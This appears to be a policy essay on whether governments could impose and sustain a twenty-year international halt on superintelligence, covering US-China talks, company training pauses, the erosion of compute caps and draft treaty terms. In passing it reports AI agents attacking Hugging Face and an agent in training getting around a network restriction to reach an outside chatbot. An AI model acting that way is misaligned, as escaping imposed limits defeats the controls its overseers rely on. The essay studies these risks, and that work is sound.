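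Six months of diplomacy have produced a commitment on military decisions and a warning channel that is still being built. For the channel to work, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

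In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline about six weeks before they signed the test ban. That is a reason for optimism, since modest arrangements can lead to larger ones, especially after a frightening crisis. But both governments wanted to limit testing then, and Trump does not want to limit AI. In Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and would not allow anyone to control and stifle superintelligence, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi spoke of preventing risks and keeping AI under human control, which is much less than an offer to stop Chinese companies.

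The new chip restrictions also complicate the talks. They took effect on the day the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry warned that it would respond if Washington went further. Export controls may keep Chinese companies behind for longer but make it harder to persuade China to join a halt. Aguirre's plan relies on both limiting access to chips and reaching an agreement with China.

### What the company pauses show

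AI companies have shown that they can stop training quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within five days, announced a much broader pause in training and testing its most capable models.

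Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said that security incidents had nothing to do with the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These examples weaken the argument that companies physically can't stop, or that stopping would take months to organize. If executives can halt a training run within days, a government with legal authority and a list of data centers could order them to do the same. But the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and they stopped mainly to fix problems so that development could continue. Executives may accept losing two weeks of training but still resist a twenty-year halt.

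The pauses also never covered all the companies at once. OpenAI said that its September decision put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. In a post of 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future, as quoted in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

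Companies would need a common measure to apply a shared limit, and OpenAI's suggestion has problems. OpenAI wants to rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. OpenAI's post leaves open who would enforce the limits.

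OpenAI's limits would rise as safety methods improve, so they would lead to superintelligence in stages. Sanders wants a permanent ban, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Still, companies that fear falling behind rivals have some reason to prefer a compulsory pause for everyone over a voluntary one they would take alone.

### Buying time with a temporary stop

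If governments can stop companies quickly but need years to set up inspections, they could begin with a temporary stop and build the permanent system during it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried this with nuclear tests, which they stopped in November 1958 while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva. The moratorium was voluntary, had no inspectors, and lasted almost three years. France had not joined and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance, and the Americans followed two weeks later.

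The treaty came nearly two years after the moratorium collapsed. Nuclear tests in that gap caused more fallout and led to better bombs, but the negotiators could still try again. A gap that long in an AI halt could defeat the whole effort, because superintelligence might arrive before negotiators got a second chance.

Biologists had more success with a shorter stop. In July 1974 prominent researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They lifted most of the suspension after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The agency funded much of the research, so it could make scientists follow its rules, and few people stood to lose much money by waiting. AI companies have many billions of dollars at stake and don't depend on a single public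 funder.

To avoid a gap between a temporary stop and permanent rules, the Sanders bill would continue the pause until the new department is ready. This is safer than a fixed expiry date, but it gives whoever controls the department a great deal of power. A president could end the pause early by appointing a compliant secretary, approving weak rules and declaring the department ready, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

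Congress has created a department quickly before. It established the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of the department was operating by March 2003. But Congress had 22 existing agencies to combine, and the attacks of September 2001 had created unusual political will. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates.

A temporary stop might have to last for years. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, and governments need until the end of 2031 to set up international inspections. If they impose a stop in mid-2028, it has to hold for three and a half years. A two-year stop would expire in mid-2030. Even if nobody made progress during it, superintelligence would arrive six months later, at the end of 2030, a year before inspections were in place.

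To hold for that long, the stop would have to cover every company close to superintelligence, including Chinese ones, from early on. Governments would have to monitor it with what they already have, such as satellite images, electricity records, reports from cloud companies, and whistleblowers. Inspectors stationed at the largest data centers would help, and a few dozen people could start that work before an international agency existed. Governments should also restrict preparations, or companies might use the stop to accumulate chips and design the training run they would begin when it ended.

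A temporary stop that lasts until legislators vote to lift it is easier to maintain but harder to adopt than one that expires after six months. A divided legislature would leave the open-ended stop in place, but opponents will see it as a permanent ban and fight it from the start, which delays its start. Supporters of a six-month stop would have to win the case for renewing it twice a year.

If superintelligence arrives in 2028, there is probably no time to pass laws, negotiate a treaty and set up inspections in the ordinary way. Trump and Xi would have to agree on a halt themselves and order their companies to comply. They met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, so they have the opportunity, though Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want such limits. An AI disaster could change his mind. If superintelligence does not arrive until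 the mid-2030s, the prospects for a halt are much better. A new American president could sign a ban in 2029, and inspectors could be at work by about 2034 if negotiations began that year and moved somewhat faster than they did for the IAEA.

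## Could a halt last twenty years?

Even if governments impose a halt in time, they have to keep it working as the technology changes and the politicians who agreed to it leave office. Compute caps are the easiest measure in the two plans to check, but they also weaken the most predictably.

### How a compute cap wears out

A compute cap limits how many operations a company may use to train a model, but not how capable the model may be. When researchers find better training methods, companies can train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed cap gradually allows capabilities it used to prevent.

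How long it holds depends on the margin and the yearly gain. The margin is how many times more compute superintelligence would need, with today's methods, than the cap allows. The yearly gain is the factor by which better methods reduce that need each year. Then:

years held = log(margin) / log(yearly gain)

Suppose superintelligence would need 1,000 times more compute than the cap allows. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it reaches the cap after about 6.3 years. If it falls by a factor of six, it takes about 3.9 years. For the cap to last twenty years, the requirement could fall by a factor of no more than about 1.41 each year.

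| Yearly gain | Margin of 10 | Margin of 1,000 | Margin of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |

Nobody knows the margin, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. But raising the estimate from a thousand to a million only doubles the time a cap would last. To last twenty years against a threefold yearly gain, a cap would need a margin of about 3.5 billion.

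A fixed cap would still delay superintelligence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, that is like having fifteen times more compute every year. If the largest training runs were already at the cap, and superintelligence needed the equivalent of a thousand times more compute, companies would reach it in about two and a half years without the cap and 6.3 years with it, through better methods alone. The delay would be less than four years.

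Cheaper chips help anyone who cheats, though they do not change what a law-abiding company may do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times, on top of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms. At those rates, a forbidden training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.1 million in five years and about $1,200 in ten. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips to catch it.

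### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries a more direct method, looking for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. It finds savings of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten times a year. The paper had little data and describes this method as quite unreliable.

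*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient over roughly a decade, compared with 22,000 times in the study by Ho and colleagues. Spread over ten years, these estimates work out to gains of 2.3 and 2.7 times a year. A cap with a margin of 1,000 would last about eight and a half years at the lower rate and seven at the higher one.

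The paper's estimates for very small training runs matter more for a halt. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, for example, the decade's improvement may have been only about twentyfold, or 1.35 times a year. At that rate, a margin of 1,000 would last 23 years. Nobody proposes a cap near that low, but the result suggests that much of the progress came from methods that work well only with a lot of compute.

Progress was also very uneven. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of roughly 350. Another discovery of that size would reduce a margin of 1,000 to about three. A cap could therefore hold comfortably for a decade and then lose most of its margin in a year. The formula does not capture this possibility because it assumes a steady yearly gain.

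### What a halt would do to the rate

These rates all come from years when companies had more compute every year and researchers could work on almost anything. A halt would probably lower them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that help models of any size from those that help only large ones. Layer normalization, which makes training more stable, is an example of the first kind, and it already sped up training for the much smaller networks of 2016. If most of the important discoveries help only large models, researchers who cannot run large experiments will have trouble finding them or even noticing that they work. A halt would also give investors less reason to fund the search.

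However, researchers would have to slow to less than a third of their recent pace for the gain to fall from threefold to 1.41-fold.

AI could instead speed up algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* points out that this progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which companies may be able to automate relatively early. If AI doubled the pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a margin of 1,000 would last just over three years. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast is some evidence for such a speedup, although METR measured overall progress and not the efficiency of algorithms alone.

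Researchers are unlikely to run out of efficiency improvements soon enough to keep the cap effective. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could do the work of about a trillion times more compute. Twenty years of threefold annual gains would multiply efficiency by about 3.5 billion, leaving room for a further factor of nearly 300. Forethought also puts the learning a person does in a lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's training cap. The comparison is loose, since evolution shaped the brain before that learning began, but it gives some reason to doubt that human-level ability requires more compute than the cap allows.

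The formula is crude in other ways. It assumes that reaching superintelligence takes a certain amount of training compute, but a company can also improve a model's answers by giving it more compute while it runs, or by building better tools around it. A different approach to AI might not need much compute. I would treat the formula as good evidence that a fixed cap cannot last twenty years by itself, but I would not rely on it to predict the year the cap would fail.

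### Aguirre's caps in 2026

When Aguirre proposed a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, he estimated that training a leading model took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since March 2025, the largest runs now use around fifteen times as much, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the biggest may have just reached the cap. This is an extrapolation, because companies publish little about their training compute.

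His other cap, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, is roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at full capacity on one model. A single copy of a model probably runs far slower than that. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a swarm, and a speed cap would do little to limit one if regulators counted each copy separately.

Models trained with much less compute than Aguirre's cap allows are already very capable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1/250 of the cap.

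Aguirre wanted the caps to prevent superintelligence, which nobody has built at any scale, so they have not failed in their main purpose. But he expects superintelligence to come from AI that designs its own successors, and METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up this work. Either the models responsible are below the cap, and it would not have stopped them, or companies have already exceeded the limit he wanted governments to enforce.

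*Keep the Future Human* would let regulators lower the caps as algorithms improve. To keep up with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, they would have to reduce the training cap from 10²⁷ to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP after ten years and 3 × 10¹⁷ after twenty. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the ten-year cap in less than two weeks, and a single chip could reach the twenty-year cap in about five minutes. Efficiency gains are probably smaller at small scales, so the compute needed for superintelligence may never fall that far. But regulators would have to worry about ordinary computers well before the twenty years were over.

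### Rules that do not depend on compute

*A Narrow Path* proposes bans on escape, self-improvement and unbounded AI that would apply regardless of how much compute a system uses. ControlAI's brief for legislators would also let regulators forbid a system from accessing outside networks, even with authorization, if they thought its access was unsafe.

Better algorithms do not weaken these rules the way they weaken a cap, because a system that can escape its environment is just as illegal in year fifteen as in year one. But inspectors still have to find violations, and that gets harder as breaking the law takes fewer chips. A company that needs 100,000 chips has to build a facility visible from space, but it could run fifty in an office.

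A commenter on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues objected that monitoring large data centers would not easily block algorithmic progress. I think this is the biggest technical gap in the plan. The ban on AIs improving AIs would stop progress from accelerating, but human researchers, who produced most of the gains in the estimates above, could still find better methods. Miotti's comparison of AI with remote workers could reveal that a model had become too capable, but only after somebody had trained it.

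### The agreement by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to close this gap with a full draft treaty, published in November 2025, that would restrict research as well as compute. The United States and China would lead it, and each could inspect the other.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. A company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep using existing models, but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them. This last rule matters because companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

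To enforce these limits, countries would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and move it to a declared, monitored facility. Someone with a cluster just below that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

The research limits cover better training methods for general AI, ways of spreading a training run across many hidden sites, and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specific applications. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, since a limit on compute alone would still let companies improve their AI through better algorithms. They worry about a sudden discovery like the transformer, about an approach unlike today's that needs few chips, and about steady progress, though that would at least give governments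 some warning.

If superintelligence needs 1,000 times more than Aguirre's cap, it needs a million times more than the lower cap. With a threefold yearly gain, the lower cap holds for 12.6 years instead of 6.3. To extend that to twenty years, the research ban would have to reduce the yearly gain from threefold to twofold, slowing progress by a little over a third. That seems achievable if most researchers obey the law. A ban that reduced the gain to 1.2 would make the cap last about 76 years, although a single large discovery could still invalidate that estimate.

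The treaty would be very intrusive. Inspectors would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so the surveillance could start small. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The fewer chips a dangerous project needs, the more of these people a government would have reason to watch.

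As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb a data center being used to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. Scher and colleagues admit the treaty could help authoritarian governments, expose secrets, and give up useful AI and America's lead, but they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. That may be true, but it will not reassure a researcher whose government uses the treaty as an excuse to watch political opponents.

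Their draft has also become outdated quickly. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and worry less about what people did with finished models. Now that AI appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic, inspectors would also have to check that nobody was using existing models to find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder and might become impossible.

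Changing the limits could be difficult too. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree. This veto prevents either country from weakening the limits alone, but it also lets either one block tighter limits. If one held out for two years while algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the existing cap would become nine times weaker. It might be better to have the cap fall automatically every year unless both countries voted to stop it.

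### Signing and then evading

Giftson T (2025) went through all six policies in *A Narrow Path* step by step and found no guarantee that they would hold for twenty years. The paper, *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, is from Apart Research's June 2025 event on the plan's weaknesses.

Another participant examined how the plan would work in China. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators who are independent enough to close a project or dissolve a company. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and may find it hard to punish a company the Party considers important. They could overlook one underreported training run at first and much more later.

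Local officials are another weak point, since they gain from investment and prestige. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city with a successful AI company could deceive safety inspectors in similar ways.

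Companies could also evade the rules without help from officials. A company might train several models, each below the compute cap, and merge them into a more capable one after an inspection. Strong competition and weak internal corporate oversight in China would make this tempting.

None of these problems is unique to China. An American governor would also hesitate to close a data center that paid a large share of local taxes. The participant does not think a treaty with China is hopeless, and suggests that the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the greater obstacle. China's civil nuclear industry is a promising model. Its regulators are not independent of the Party either, but international inspectors can check their work. A treaty could ask for competent regulators and proof of their work instead of independence, which China will not grant.

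The most serious problem over twenty years is that a government may sign a halt agreement sincerely and later change its mind. China currently has trouble making advanced chips in large numbers, so it has reasons to keep its access to foreign ones. By year ten of a halt it might make its own, and sanctions would then deter it less. American export controls give China a strong reason to reach that point sooner.

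### How long arms control has lasted

Some agreements between rivals have lasted longer than twenty years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, and Russia inherited it. It was meant to be permanent, but the United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. The treaty limiting missile defenses lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

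The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, left in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and continued its program despite UN sanctions.

This is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons. But if Scher and colleagues are right that a single uncontrolled system anywhere threatens everyone, one country acting as North Korea did would be enough to defeat the superintelligence treaty.

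The record on biological weapons is worse. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. A defector revealed its scale to the West in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. The Soviet government had kept it going for most of the twenty years that Miotti wants a halt to last. The convention had no inspectors, so a treaty that allowed them should do better. Large data centers are also easier to find than laboratories. But research on algorithms, like biological research, is harder to find because a small group can do it in an ordinary building.

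Nuclear treaties could also set a number of missiles or a maximum range and leave it unchanged for decades, because a missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers stayed just as dangerous. But the compute limit in an AI treaty would need constant revision, so a hostile government could damage the treaty just by refusing to update it.

### A fixed term or an exit condition

A fixed term is easier to accept than an open-ended one, because a leader who gives up superintelligence for twenty years can tell voters and generals that the sacrifice will end. A known end date also helps companies plan, but it lets everyone else prepare for the end of the halt too.

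Something like this happened with battleships. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets and scrap dozens of large warships, and later extended a pause in building battleships to the end of 1936. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the agreement when the limits expired, and began designing the largest battleships ever built. Britain started building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed to.

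In year eighteen of a twenty-year AI halt, governments could collect chips, train engineers and design the first training run they would start when it ended. Each would suspect the others of doing the same, and might decide to leave early. Game theorists know that cooperation can break down when both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has much reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on.

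If a halt ended only when certain conditions were met, countries would have no end date to prepare for. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift their restrictions only after researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls against misuse. A country would have more reason to stay in the halt, because there would be no set date when its rivals became free to race. It would also have a reason to fund safety research, because the halt could not end without it.

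People can disagree about whether an exit condition has been met. A country that is behind could keep denying that the condition has been met to stop its rival from resuming development, while a country that is ahead could press its scientists to say that it has. A government that thinks alignment is impossible will regard the halt as permanent, which could make it less willing to sign.

In practice, either kind of halt lasts only until an important country leaves. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. A country that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to comply. A notice period may also do little to delay a departure. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended that notice a day before it took effect,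 and claimed in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

Hardware could give countries more to lose by leaving a halt. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that do a set amount of work and then stop until a regulator renews their permission. Scher and colleagues consider chips that need approval from several countries, or switches with which the United States and China could disable each other's data centers. A country that left would lose the use of its chips even if it refused to cooperate. But generals on both sides would hate to give a rival such a switch, and secure versions may take two to five years to develop.

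A compromise could follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it for a limited period or forever. In 1995 they made it permanent. By then they had seen it work, and most of them had organized their nuclear industries around it. An AI treaty could set a minimum of twenty years, after which governments would review the halt. The treaty would continue automatically unless its members agreed that the exit condition had been met, so there would be no set date on which they were free to start racing.
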